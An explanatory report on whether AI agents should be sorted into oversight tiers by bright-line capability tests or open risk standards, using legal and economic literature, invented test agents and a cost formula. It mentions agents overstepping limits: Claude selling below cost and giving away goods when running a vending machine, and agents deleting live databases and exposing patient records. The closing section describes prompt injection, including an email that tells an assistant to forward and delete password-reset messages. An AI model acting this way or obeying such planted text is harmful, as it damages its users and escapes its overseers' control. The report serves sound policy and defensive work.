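# Bright-line capability tests versus open risk standards for tiering AI agent oversight

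## AI agents, oversight tiers and two ways to draw the line

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, screen job applicants and process invoices. The harm an agent could do ranges from ordering the wrong supplies to emptying a bank account or wiping a database. Governments that want to supervise the dangerous agents without overburdening the rest need to sort agents into classes, with heavier duties for the riskier classes.

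Officials can draw the line in two broad ways. They can write a simple test of whether an agent can do certain things, such as make payments or run code, and impose the duties on every agent that meets it. Or they can state a general aim, such as stricter oversight for agents that pose a high risk, and leave firms and inspectors to judge each agent in its setting. Lawyers call the simple test a bright-line rule and the general aim an open standard. The choice between them is much older than AI, and lawyers and economists have compared their costs.

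### How an agent acts

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that sense and change their surroundings with some autonomy, use tools when a goal requires them and adapt as circumstances change. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) puts more weight on independence, describing systems that pursue complex goals "with only limited human oversight". The European Union's AI Act has no legal definition of an agent, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper instead lists five working traits: an agent plans, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps by itself, changes something in the outside world and adjusts its plan to the results.

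Nannini and colleagues count a system as an agent even if a person must confirm its every action, but such a system fits badly with a definition that includes "limited human oversight". A system that only gives advice changes nothing outside itself, so it lacks one of the five traits. A firm could therefore dispute whether its product is an agent before anyone asks how strictly to supervise it.

A language model on its own produces only text. *How tool use works*, a developers' guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes how tools turn that text into action. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and an input format. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as an order with a product number and a quantity. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes; separate software reads the request, carries out the operation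 and sends back the result. The model then writes either another request, which repeats the cycle, or a final answer.

That division of labour is useful to regulators. An inspector can read the list of tools, and before a request is executed, software can log it, block it, or hold it until a person agrees.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of about 177,000 publicly available tools, sorts them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Tools range from narrow ones, such as one that can only transfer a cryptocurrency, to general ones, such as those that let an agent control a web browser or run any code. An agent that buys a share may run on the same model as a chatbot that recommends it, but the agent also has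 a tool for making the purchase.

### What an oversight tier demands

An oversight tier is a class of agents that carries a fixed set of duties. A light tier might require a firm only to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. A strict tier might require the firm to register the agent with a public authority, log every tool request, have a person approve certain actions and submit the agent to outside testers before release.

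Outside testing is probably the least familiar of these duties. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes one form of it. A developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent never exceeds a stated level of independence. The body would run its own private tests and, if the results supported the evidence, issue a certificate for that level. A new tool or working environment could invalidate the certificate and require the developer to repeat the procedure, though a small change would get a faster review. Recertification would be a continuing burden for a company that updates its agent every week.

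So an agent's classification can greatly affect which duties apply to it. Most of the EU AI Act's substantive duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily high-risk ones.

### Speed limits and careful driving

A bright-line rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour in town, has content that legislators fix in advance, and applying it takes little judgement. An open standard, such as a duty to drive with care, states a general aim or a list of factors, and officials decide case by case what it requires. A capability test is a bright-line rule that sorts things by an observable function. For example, a law might require a licence for any scooter able to exceed 45 kilometres an hour, even if its owner never goes above 30.

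Speed is a measurable proxy for the danger legislators care about, and a rule based on a proxy can be wrong in two ways. Over-inclusion means placing an agent in a stricter tier than its risk warrants, as when a speed limit penalises someone driving at 60 on an empty, dry road. Under-inclusion means leaving out an agent whose risk does warrant strict treatment; the same speed limit allows a driver to do 48 on black ice. Open standards also produce both errors when the people applying them misjudge a case.

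Gaming means changing a product's design, description or paperwork to land in a lighter tier without lowering the risk. For example, a scooter maker might fit a speed limiter that any owner can easily remove. Administrability is how cheaply, quickly and consistently firms and officials can apply a test. A speed limit is easier to administer than a rule against careless driving, because a roadside camera can check thousands of cars a day, while a careless driving charge requires a police officer, witnesses and perhaps a court.

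Some laws combine the two approaches in a rebuttable presumption, a classification that a bright-line test sets automatically but that evidence can overturn. In a rear-end collision, for example, the rear driver is presumed to be at fault unless they can show otherwise.

### What to measure, and how exactly to word it

Anyone who writes a test for agents must choose what to measure and, separately, how precisely to word the measure. There are many proposals for what to measure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents by autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes four axes for banks and similar institutions: how much the agent does on its own, where it may work, what it may do, and what contains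 it. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent's legal position depends on its field, the kind of outside actions it performs and whose rights those actions affect.

Capability and autonomy are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised, and another that has many tools but stops to ask its user for guidance. The first has more autonomy but far less capability. Stein adds that autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system, not on its tools. A coding agent may ask before each command or run dozens from a single instruction, depending on its settings. A test of autonomy therefore measures something a customer may be able to change after the regulator has assessed the system.

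More autonomy does not always mean more risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* defines its tiers partly by what happens when the agent cannot continue. In the highest tier, the system puts itself into a tested safe state as far as possible. Such an agent may be safer than one a tier lower that relies on an unreliable human to step in.

In practice these measures overlap. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for themselves, lists seven agent types, including "autonomous agents" (a degree of independence), "tool-using agents" (a capability) and "coding assistants" (a use). It gives Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as an example of a coding assistant. But Claude Code also uses tools and can work unsupervised for long stretches, so it arguably fits all three types. If each type carried different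 duties, a firm would need to know which set applied.

Whatever the measure, a legislator can word it exactly or loosely:

| What the test measures | Exact wording | Loose wording |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Executes transactions | Can take consequential actions |
| Use | Ranks job applicants | Works in a sensitive field |
| Autonomy | Takes more than ten steps between human confirmations | Has significant autonomy |
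| Size | Serves more than one million users | Operates on a large scale |

"Executes transactions" is a capability test. "Significant autonomy" sounds equally technical but is an open standard, because two inspectors could look at the same agent and disagree about whether it qualifies. Even a capability test is exact only to a degree. The legislator would have to specify, for example, whether an agent executes a transaction when it fills a shopping basket but leaves a person to press the button.

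### Four test agents

This report uses four invented agents to compare schemes. Each poses a problem for at least one way of drawing the line.

The shopping agent buys household goods, up to 50 euros an order. Because it spends money, a test based on transactions would cover it even though a single mistake costs little, which makes the test over-inclusive. Small purchases can still cause trouble, though, and the cap limits the size of each order but not the number of orders. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues call the losses trivial, but not the implications for governance.

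The coding agent runs code with write access inside a company network. It is hard to classify because one tool can do the work of many others. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login details, or through code with the right access tokens. If a regulator lists payments, emails and file deletion as separate capabilities, an agent with none of those tools may still be able to do all three by writing a short program. Agents used in companies have already deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Yet "runs code" also describes an agent that can access only a practice exercise. The harm the coding agent could do depends on what the network lets it reach.

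The advice-only agent recommends medication doses but cannot act on them. It uses tools to look up a patient's weight or a drug's interactions, but it changes nothing, and a nurse or patient decides what to do. A bright-line test based on the ability to act would be under-inclusive here, because a wrong dose can kill even if the agent doesn't administer it. Stein correctly observes that faulty agents limited to reasoning tools can deceive users but cannot themselves act, but this limit doesn't protect a patient whose nurse follows bad advice. European data protection law offers one way to think about such cases. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), reports that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the 2023 SCHUFA case that generating a score about a person can itself be an automated decision if another firm bases its own decision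 decisively on that score. The ruling concerns personal data rather than patient safety, but its reasoning depends on actual influence, and a recommended dose that staff nearly always give has a lot of influence.

The payment agent prepares transfers, and a person approves them one by one, usually without reading them. A human formally controls every payment but may provide little real supervision, as evidence from programming suggests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, slipping one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

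Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check. The testers were also not guarding their own projects, so people approving real payments may well do better. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that people do read when the question seems worth reading. Still, the decline from 17% to 5% within a session is evidence against the idea that human approval is enough.

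Under existing EU guidelines that the AEPD quotes, a firm cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and the AEPD adds that they need enough time to do so. Someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day would have to read 21 pages a minute. An inspector can see from the software whether an approval button exists, but it takes much more work to find out whether anyone reads the material before pressing it.

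### Schuett's criteria for a good definition

Whether a test suits these four agents is partly a legal question, since the test determines who the law applies to. *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, a paper by Schuett revised after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, draws six requirements for legal definitions of scope from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. Schuett then assesses three kinds of definition against them, based on technical approach (how developers build a system), application (what people use it for) and capability (what it can do). The assessments of the last two are most relevant to agents.

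| Requirement | What it means | Definitions by capability | Definitions by application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leaves out cases that need no regulation | Fail | Meet |
| Not under-inclusive | Covers the cases that need regulation | Fail | Fail |
| Precise | People can tell clearly whether a case falls under it | Meet | Meet |
| Understandable | Non-experts can apply it, at least in principle | Meet | Meet |
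| Practicable | Applying it takes little effort and only information that people usually have | Meet | Meet |
| Flexible | It can absorb technical progress | Meet | Debatable |

Capability definitions fail because systems with the same capability can pose very different risks. Schuett notes that an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but their risks have little in common. Capability is still somewhat informative, since an assistant that can buy things poses risks that one for birthday reminders does not. But it is not enough on its own, and Schuett recommends combining it with other elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that developers built with one particular training method. Combining elements reduces over-inclusion, but it also gives firms more ways to avoid the rule, because a product that misses any one condition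 is not covered.

The grades are Schuett's own judgement, and Schuett calls the scoring in a similar table in the same paper necessarily subjective. The table also rates capability definitions slightly too favourably. One of Schuett's own examples of a capability is the ability to make decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect", a phrase from the EU's data protection law, and lawyers could argue at length over what counts as "similarly significant".

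The six requirements cover most of what matters in comparing schemes. Two concern fit, and three others (precision, understandability and practicability) together come close to administrability. The requirements put open standards at an initial disadvantage, because a test that officials fill in case by case can hardly be precise beforehand. Schuett considers the reply that courts regularly deal with vague terms, and answers that vagueness comes in degrees and that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. Schuett concedes that lawyers from common-law countries are more comfortable with this approach than those trained in civil law.

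The six requirements don't address gaming, in which a firm redesigns its product to fall just outside the definition. The flexibility requirement deals only with technical progress. A definition could meet all six requirements when it takes effect and fit badly a year later just because firms had gamed it.

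## The economics of rules and standards

Schuett lists six requirements for a good definition, but a legislator can rarely satisfy all of them at once. Sharper wording tends to make a test easier to apply but worse at identifying the dangerous cases. Since the 1970s, lawyers and economists have tried to measure such gains and losses on one scale, usually money. They conclude that the choice between sharper and looser wording should depend on a few quantities, at least some of which a regulator can estimate.

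### Three ways to retire a pilot

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, Yale Law Journal, 1983) breaks precision into three qualities. Transparency means the words have well-defined meanings that everyone in the relevant community accepts. Accessibility means people can apply the rule to a real situation without too much effort. Congruence means the rule produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted, so over-inclusion and under-inclusion are both failures of congruence.

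Diver's example is a US aviation rule that barred commercial airline pilots from flying after their 60th birthday. Diver supposes that the policymaker really wants to retire pilots once the expected cost of their accidents exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements, and drafts three versions of the rule. Each has a natural equivalent for AI agents:

| Rule for pilots | Equivalent for AI agents | Strength | Weakness |
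|---|---|---|---|
| No one over 60 may fly | Strict tier for agents that execute transactions | Everyone reads it the same way | Grounds many fit pilots and may miss unfit younger ones |
| No one who poses an unreasonable risk may fly | Strict tier for agents that pose an unreasonable risk | Looks close to the real aim | People interpret it very differently |
| Tables of age, experience, eyesight and blood pressure show who may fly | Tables of spending limits, access rights and number of users show which tier applies | Objective and possibly accurate | Hard to apply |

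The "unreasonable risk" version contains only one question, but an official may have to consider everything in the tables to answer it properly. It also matches the policymaker's aim only if readers take "unreasonable" to mean what the policymaker had in mind. Diver warns that a regulator who replaces vague words with exact ones may just "substitute errors of misspecification for errors of misapplication", meaning that the drafter puts the line in the wrong place instead of the inspector misjudging it.

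Compromises have the same problems. If the regulator keeps the age limit but exempts pilots who are "reasonably healthy", the exemption is vague. Diver's deliberately silly alternative, an exemption for pilots who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, is exact but has little to do with flying. Adding a list of factors to the "unreasonable risk" version doesn't help much either. Officials who must consider a pilot's age, alertness, skill and experience still need to know what each factor means and how much weight to give it, and a regulator that specifies all that has recreated the tables. Many proposals for AI agents are lists of this kind, with autonomy and scale in place of age and alertness.

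Diver suggests measuring the three qualities by experiment, but warns that the measurements would be expensive and only approximate. Researchers would ask a sample of people to apply a draft rule to hypothetical cases. Agreement among their answers would indicate transparency, agreement with the rulemaker's preferred answers would indicate congruence, and the time people took would indicate accessibility. A regulator could run this trial on the four test agents with fifty compliance officers. Applying "executes transactions", the officers would probably give quick, near-unanimous answers about the shopping agent and the advice-only agent, though not the answers the regulator wanted. They might well disagree about the payment agent.

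The best degree of precision varies from rule to rule. Diver expects regulators to choose exact wording when they handle many cases, and reports that the Mine Safety and Health Administration had both the largest caseload and the most transparent standard for setting penalties of four US agencies in an earlier study. Committees tend towards vague wording because members who disagree about where to draw a line can often agree on a phrase. Licensing rules also tend to be vague, because a licence depends on a prediction about future conduct, often in a complicated setting such as a new competitor's entry into a market. Rules for licences that officials issue in bulk, such as driving licences, are an exception.

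Assigning an agent to an oversight tier, like granting a licence, depends on a prediction. Diver's reasoning would therefore favour open wording for a few very consequential agents, such as one that helps to run a power grid, and exact wording for the thousands that answer customers or process invoices. Diver did part of this research for ACUS, the US government's advisory body on administrative procedure, which favoured precision more generally. It urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, to put its registration policies into rules "to the maximum feasible extent".

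### Before or after people act

Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that the important difference is whether the law gets its content before or after people act. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out in advance what the law should require. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to predict what an official will decide, and the official then has to work out what the law requires in each case.

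Rules therefore suit situations that come up often. Suppose a study to find out which coding agents are dangerous costs 200,000 euros. If a thousand firms use coding agents, a regulator who pays for the study and publishes a rule saves those firms and their inspectors from repeating much of the work. If only three firms use them, the regulator may as well wait for a case. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law requires when they can easily find out what that is, so conduct tends to follow a published rule more closely than a standard whose content nobody has yet spelled out.

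Kaplow treats simplicity as separate from the choice between rules and standards. People who call rules crude are usually comparing a simple rule with a complex standard. Diver's tables are a rule, and they could fit individual pilots quite well. An inspector with ten minutes might apply an open standard by asking only whether the agent handles money, which would be as crude as a one-line capability test and harder for firms to predict. A regulator who dislikes the errors of a simple rule can write a more detailed rule instead of abandoning rules.

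Even detailed rules can cause problems once they are in force, as Sunstein (1995) argues in *Problems with Rules*. Circumstances change after the rules are drafted, and a sharp edge lets people do something equally harmful just outside it. Officials who think a rule produces absurd results may quietly stop applying it, so they still exercise discretion, but out of sight. Sunstein doesn't think the answer is to have no rules. His suggestions include letting officials and citizens soften a rule's hard edges, judging the merits of rules and discretion in each context, and using rules that allocate entitlements without dictating outcomes. An example of the last is a charge on harm, where the state sets the price and each firm decides whether preventing the harm is cheaper than paying.

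### A cost formula

A short formula can hold most of these arguments:

**total cost = F + N[c + (1 − p)aK + pbH]**

F is the cost of drafting the test, and N is the number of agents. Classifying one agent costs the firm and the regulator a combined c. A share p of the agents is hazardous. The over-inclusion rate a is the share of harmless agents placed in the strict tier, and K is the average cost of each such mistake. The under-inclusion rate b is the share of hazardous agents left out of the strict tier, and H is the average cost of each such mistake.

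The formula's terms match three of Diver's four cost headings: making the rule, applying it, and over- and under-inclusion. The remaining heading, compliance, enters the formula indirectly, because firms that evade a test raise b.

The following comparison uses invented numbers. Of 10,000 agents, 5% are hazardous. Putting a harmless agent in the strict tier wastes 20,000 euros, and leaving a hazardous one out costs 500,000 euros on average.

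| | Capability rule | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of classifying one agent (c) | €500 | €15,000 |
| Harmless agents in the strict tier (a) | 40% | 10% |
| Hazardous agents outside it (b) | 20% | 10% |
| Drafting (F) | €5 million | €1 million |
| Classifying all agents | €5 million | €150 million |
| Over-inclusion | €76 million | €19 million |
| Under-inclusion | €50 million | €25 million |
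| **Total** | **€136 million** | **€195 million** |

The rule puts 3,800 harmless agents in the strict tier and leaves out 100 hazardous ones, compared with 950 and 50 under the standard. If the rule covers agents that execute transactions, the shopping agent is among the 3,800 and the advice-only agent is among the 100. Despite these extra errors, the rule costs 59 million euros less overall because individual assessments are so expensive.

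Kaplow's point about frequency applies here to the number of agents, N. Each agent costs 13,100 euros under the rule and 19,400 under the standard, but the rule costs 4 million euros more to draft. The standard is therefore cheaper overall until there are about 635 agents, when the saving of 6,300 euros per agent covers the extra drafting cost.

Other assumptions matter just as much. With 10,000 agents, the standard becomes cheaper if unnecessary strict treatment costs more than about 41,000 euros per agent, rather than the assumed 20,000. Strict duties can easily cost that much. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a 2014 US government report in which the average environmental impact statement for a federal project took 1,675 days and cost between $250,000 and $2 million. The standard also becomes cheaper if the average missed hazard costs more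 than about 1.7 million euros. A few disasters could push the average that high, and regulators have little experience to help them estimate how often agents will cause one.

The choice between a bright-line test and an open standard depends partly on what the strict tier requires. Wrongly placing harmless agents in that tier does little damage if it requires only registration and logging, but the regulator has more reason to pay for careful classification if it requires months of outside testing.

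### Redesigning an agent to escape a rule

The figure of 136 million euros is based on the assumption that firms won't change their agents. But firms can read a rule before they design a product, and makers of chips and drones have built products to fall just under legal thresholds. A firm that wants to avoid a test for agents that "execute transactions" might add an approval button that employees press without looking. The hypothetical payment agent has such a button, and it may be almost as risky as it would be without one.

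Suppose firms redesign half of the hazardous agents that the rule would have placed in the strict tier so that they fall outside it. The share of hazardous agents outside the tier rises from 20% to 60%, and the cost of under-inclusion rises from 50 million to 150 million euros. This brings the rule's total cost to 236 million, compared with 195 million for the standard. Each extra percentage point of hazardous agents outside the tier costs 2.5 million, so the rule becomes more expensive than the standard once firms have moved out about 24 percentage points, or about 30% of the hazardous agents it originally covered.

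This calculation slightly overstates the rule's cost, because firms with harmless agents also want to escape the strict tier, and society gains when they do. If half of the wrongly included harmless agents escape along with half of the hazardous ones, the rule costs 198 million euros, only slightly more than the standard. On that assumption, the two cost the same at about 48% evasion. These figures leave out what firms spend on redesign, which is mostly waste.

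Tax law has long faced this problem. David Weisbach argued in 1999 that taxpayers' planning changes which transactions are common. A drafter might reasonably ignore a transaction that almost nobody carries out, but if the rule taxes it too lightly, advisers will sell it to their clients and it will become common. Drafters then add an exception, advisers work around the exception, and the rule grows more complicated. A regulator who estimates b from the agents on the market before a rule takes effect would make the same mistake, because firms will copy the odd designs that the rule misses.

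### Strategic behaviour under standards

Firms can game standards as well as rules, as Weisbach later helped to show. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that must set one requirement for a group of firms, such as how much capital banks must hold. Each bank knows what compliance would cost it, but the regulator does not.

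Suppose a precaution is worth 100 to the public and costs 60 for some banks and 160 for others. The regulator would like only the low-cost banks to take it, but can't tell which banks those are. Requiring it of every bank produces a net gain of 40 for each low-cost bank and a net loss of 60 for each high-cost one. A regulator that has to write a rule in advance should therefore require the precaution only if it believes more than 60% of the banks have low costs.

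With a standard, the regulator instead announces that banks must take due care, watches what they do and then sets the requirement. Banks that did too little must pay extra to make changes late, and banks that did too much have wasted money. But the regulator learns about costs from the banks' choices. If there are many small banks, none can noticeably influence the requirement, so the information is often good enough to justify the late changes. The information is worth more when the regulator was more uncertain at the start.

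One large bank can exploit the same arrangement. Suppose it has low costs and could take the precaution now for 60, and the precaution is worth 100 to the public. If the bank waits, a late change adds 50, so the precaution costs 110. A regulator who cares about total welfare will then excuse the bank, because the precaution costs more than it is worth. The bank can foresee this, so it does nothing. If the regulator had fixed a rule first and stuck to it, the bank would have complied at a cost of 60.

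The bank has changed where the regulator draws the line, rather than disguising its risk to reach a lighter tier, and the public ends up with less protection than it could have had. A large AI developer could similarly release an agent without detailed logs, wait until thousands of customers have built it into their systems, and then argue, perhaps truthfully, that adding logs would cost more than it is worth. A logging rule published before the release would leave the developer less room for this argument.

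Kotowski and colleagues describe rules as immune to such posturing, but they assume that regulators enforce rules perfectly and leave out the kind of avoidance that Weisbach studied in tax law. Their model therefore shows that firms can manipulate standards, but not that they manipulate standards more than rules. A fair comparison has to include both posturing under standards and avoidance of rules. In the worked example where half the hazardous agents are redesigned, the standard stays cheaper only while it misses fewer than about 26% of hazardous agents. Large firms might push the miss rate past that figure with selective tests and reassuring risk assessments, especially if inspectors rely on the firms' own paperwork.

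Companies can also influence a rule while officials are writing it. *General and Specific Legal Rules* (Mahoney and Sanchirico, 2004) models people who each run one risky activity. More care in any activity benefits everyone equally, but the person running it bears the whole cost. The rulemaker knows neither the costs nor the benefits and believes what people say. If every activity has its own rule, each person lobbies only about their own. In a group of 100, each person counts all of the cost of care but only one hundredth of the benefit, so every rule comes out too lax. If a single rule covers all the activities, anyone who weakens it also loses protection from everyone else's activities, and the bias disappears. However, a single rule fits poorly when the activities differ a lot.

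This complicates the advice to write more detailed rules. Separate tests for shopping, coding and medical agents could suit each type better than one general test, but the regulator would need information from the makers of each type, who may have little incentive to give it accurately.

Weak enforcement may also favor standards. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) examines governments that sometimes leave their laws unenforced because enforcement is expensive. When a government ignores clear violations of a rule, firms can infer that it lacks the capacity to act and break the rule with less fear of punishment. When it ignores a possible violation of a standard, firms can't be sure whether it lacks capacity or thought the conduct acceptable, and some may comply out of caution. A new AI agency with few inspectors might therefore get more compliance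 from a vague duty than from a precise one, at least until firms learned how few inspectors it had.

### Mixed forms

Lawmakers can combine a bright line with some case-by-case judgement, and the savings can be large because officials then examine only some of the agents.

A rebuttable presumption lets firms whose agents fall in the strict tier try to show that the agents don't belong there. Suppose a firm can pay 15,000 euros for a review as accurate as the open standard. A firm with a harmless agent has a 90% chance of avoiding 20,000 euros of unnecessary duties, so the review is worth 18,000 euros to it on average and it applies. If a hazardous agent's duties cost the same, its firm has only a 10% chance of escaping them, which makes the review worth 2,000 euros on average, too little to justify applying. The 3,800 reviews cost 57 million euros and save 68 million in duties, so the total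 cost of the original rule, without evasion, falls from 136 million to about 125 million.

If the state pays for the reviews instead, firms with hazardous agents have nothing to lose by applying. Their 400 reviews cost another 6 million euros, and the 40 wrong approvals cause 20 million in harm. The total rises to about 151 million, which is worse than the plain rule. Charging for reviews deters these applications only if firms know whether their own agents are hazardous, and the fee may also be too high for a small company with a harmless product. Diver warns more generally that handling requests for exceptions can consume many of the resources that a bright line was supposed to save.

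An anti-avoidance clause works in the opposite direction, by letting officials apply a rule to something it technically leaves out. For example, a tax authority may argue that a company's share buyback was really a dividend, but a company that pays a dividend can't normally claim later that it was a buyback. This one-sidedness makes sense because the company chose the form of the transaction and could have chosen another. Weisbach argued that these clauses let the basic rule stay simple, because drafters no longer have to anticipate every trick.

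The strict tier might cover any agent that executes transactions, plus any agent whose maker designed it mainly to avoid that description. Suppose officials in the worked example review 1,000 suspicious agents, including all 200 that firms redesigned to escape the tier. With the accuracy of the open standard, they return 180 of the 200 to the strict tier and wrongly add 80 harmless agents. The total cost falls from 236 million to about 163 million euros, less than the cost of using the standard for everyone. But this saving depends on officials knowing which agents to review. They would also have to decide whether the button on the payment agent is there for safety, as its maker will certainly claim, or for avoidance.

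Regulators can also begin with a standard and make it more precise as they learn. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Governments would first require developers to follow high-level principles, such as keeping systems safe and secure, though they could write some requirements as specific rules from the start. Regulators and outside parties would closely monitor compliance, and the state would quickly build its own expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time.

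The recommendation depends on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues assume that people understand the risks poorly and that the risks are changing fast, and that many safety practices are immature. They assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices, have incentives that differ from the public interest, and can cope with uncertainty. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information, but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If some of these assumptions are false, they say, a more rule-heavy approach may be better.

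The last assumption is reasonable for a handful of large developers with legal departments, but much less so for thousands of small firms that run agents built on those developers' models. The cost formula also favours open standards for the large developers, since standards are cheaper when there are few cases. But Kotowski and colleagues find the most scope for strategic behaviour in markets with a few large firms. The plan that Schuett and colleagues propose therefore depends on the close supervision they call for, because without it the largest developers could shape the later rules by what they choose to build now.

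Lower courts turn broad standards into more definite rules over many cases. The US Supreme Court sometimes forbids them to do so. Coenen (2014) argues in *Rules Against Rulification* that it should do this sparingly, because it shuts lower courts out of lawmaking and makes it harder for the Supreme Court to refine its own standards. An AI regulator would lose a similar benefit if it decided cases under an open standard but kept its reasons secret, because each firm would have to work out what the standard requires without guidance from earlier decisions.

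Regulators sometimes move away from detailed rules. The US derivatives regulator dropped a detailed proposal on automated trading and adopted broad principles instead. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson is sceptical of writing special rules for new technology at all. Dickinson argues that legislators can't predict how a technology will develop, that large companies tend to influence the result, and that US agencies now face so many procedural hurdles that they often avoid updating their rules. Dickinson would rather rely on the general law of fraud, contract and negligence, which judges can adapt case by case.

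Outdated rules are a serious worry for agents, whose makers can add new tools in a week. But general law mostly works after the damage, through claims for compensation. As Kotowski and colleagues note about banks, liability deters little when the possible harm is far greater than what the firm could pay. A start-up whose agent wipes out a hospital's records may go bankrupt. General law also doesn't classify agents in advance, so it can't by itself determine which ones need outside testing before release.

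### Using AI to apply the law

In the worked example, the standard's biggest expense is assessing each agent, at 15,000 euros. If that fell below about 9,100 euros, the standard would cost less than the rule even without any evasion. If it fell to 500 euros, the same as for the rule, the standard's total would be 50 million euros against 136 million. Much therefore depends on whether AI can do the assessing.

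Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that AI would make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would state a complex goal, and machines would translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". A person facing a legal choice would receive the command that applied, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. For example, a driver might see a speed limit calculated for the road, the car and the current weather. The limit would give the driver the certainty of a rule and fit the situation as closely as a standard would.

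In Kaplow's terms, though, a micro-directive is still a rule, because the driver learns its content before acting. AI makes very detailed rules easy to write and follow. Diver's tables for pilots failed on accessibility, but a computer could look up the answer in a second. Capability tests would benefit too, since a regulator might replace "executes transactions" with an automatic calculation based on an agent's spending limits, access rights and record of errors.

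Someone would still have to set the machine's goal. If the regulator can't say how many wrongly restricted shopping agents are worth one missed medical error, the machine's directives will reflect a trade-off that nobody chose. Eliot (2020), in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, raises the related problem of brittleness, the danger that automatically produced directives will break down in situations they don't fit. Gaming could also get worse. If firms can query the regulator's system as often as they like, they can try thousands of slightly different designs until one lands in the lighter tier. Keeping the system secret would prevent this, but firms would then lose the certainty that micro-directives are meant to provide.

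O'Keefe and Frazier expect a more modest change, which they call automated compliance. AI would perform many of the tasks that regulation creates for firms, including running safety tests, compiling reports, watching for incidents and notifying the authorities. They cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. Paul Ohm, a law professor, expects AI to cut the cost of compliance almost to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier think more of the cost will remain. Besides doing paperwork, a firm may have to redesign its product, and money spent on compliance isn't available for anything else.

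AI's effect on the choice between rules and standards depends partly on whose work it makes cheaper. The classification cost c includes the regulator's share. If firms can generate a 200-page risk assessment for a few euros while officials still have to read each one themselves, an open standard could become harder to administer. O'Keefe and Frazier accordingly argue that automation works best when regulators automate their own tasks too. Cheaper compliance also lowers K, the cost of putting a harmless agent in the strict tier, which favours a crude rule. AI could therefore favour either a rule or a standard, depending on whether it reduces the cost of classifying agents faster than the cost of complying with strict duties.

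O'Keefe and Frazier propose delaying some regulations until compliance is cheap. Their "automatability trigger" is a clause under which a regulation takes effect only when AI tools can largely automate compliance with it, for instance when the cost falls below a set amount. This would protect small companies from duties they can't yet afford. But somebody has to measure the cost, and the firms know it better than the regulator. Any firm that would rather postpone the regulation has a reason to report that compliance is still expensive and no reason to build the tools that would lower the cost.

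## Simple capability tests: Meta's Rule of Two and permission ladders

A test such as "executes transactions" depends on a single function. Engineers deciding which agents may run unattended have written other simple tests, some based on a combination of functions and some on a ranking of the agent's tools.

Meta, the company that owns Facebook, published a combination test in October 2025. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

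- A: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs, such as web pages or emails from strangers.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state, for example by editing a file or moving money, or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session, which is one run with a single context window (the text the model has in view). If an agent needs all three for a task and can't start a fresh session partway through, Meta says it should not operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

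### Prompt injection and the rule's ancestors

The rule responds to prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an agent will read. Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, and can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those in the page. An attacker can therefore email someone's AI assistant and tell it to forward its owner's password-reset messages, then delete them from the inbox.

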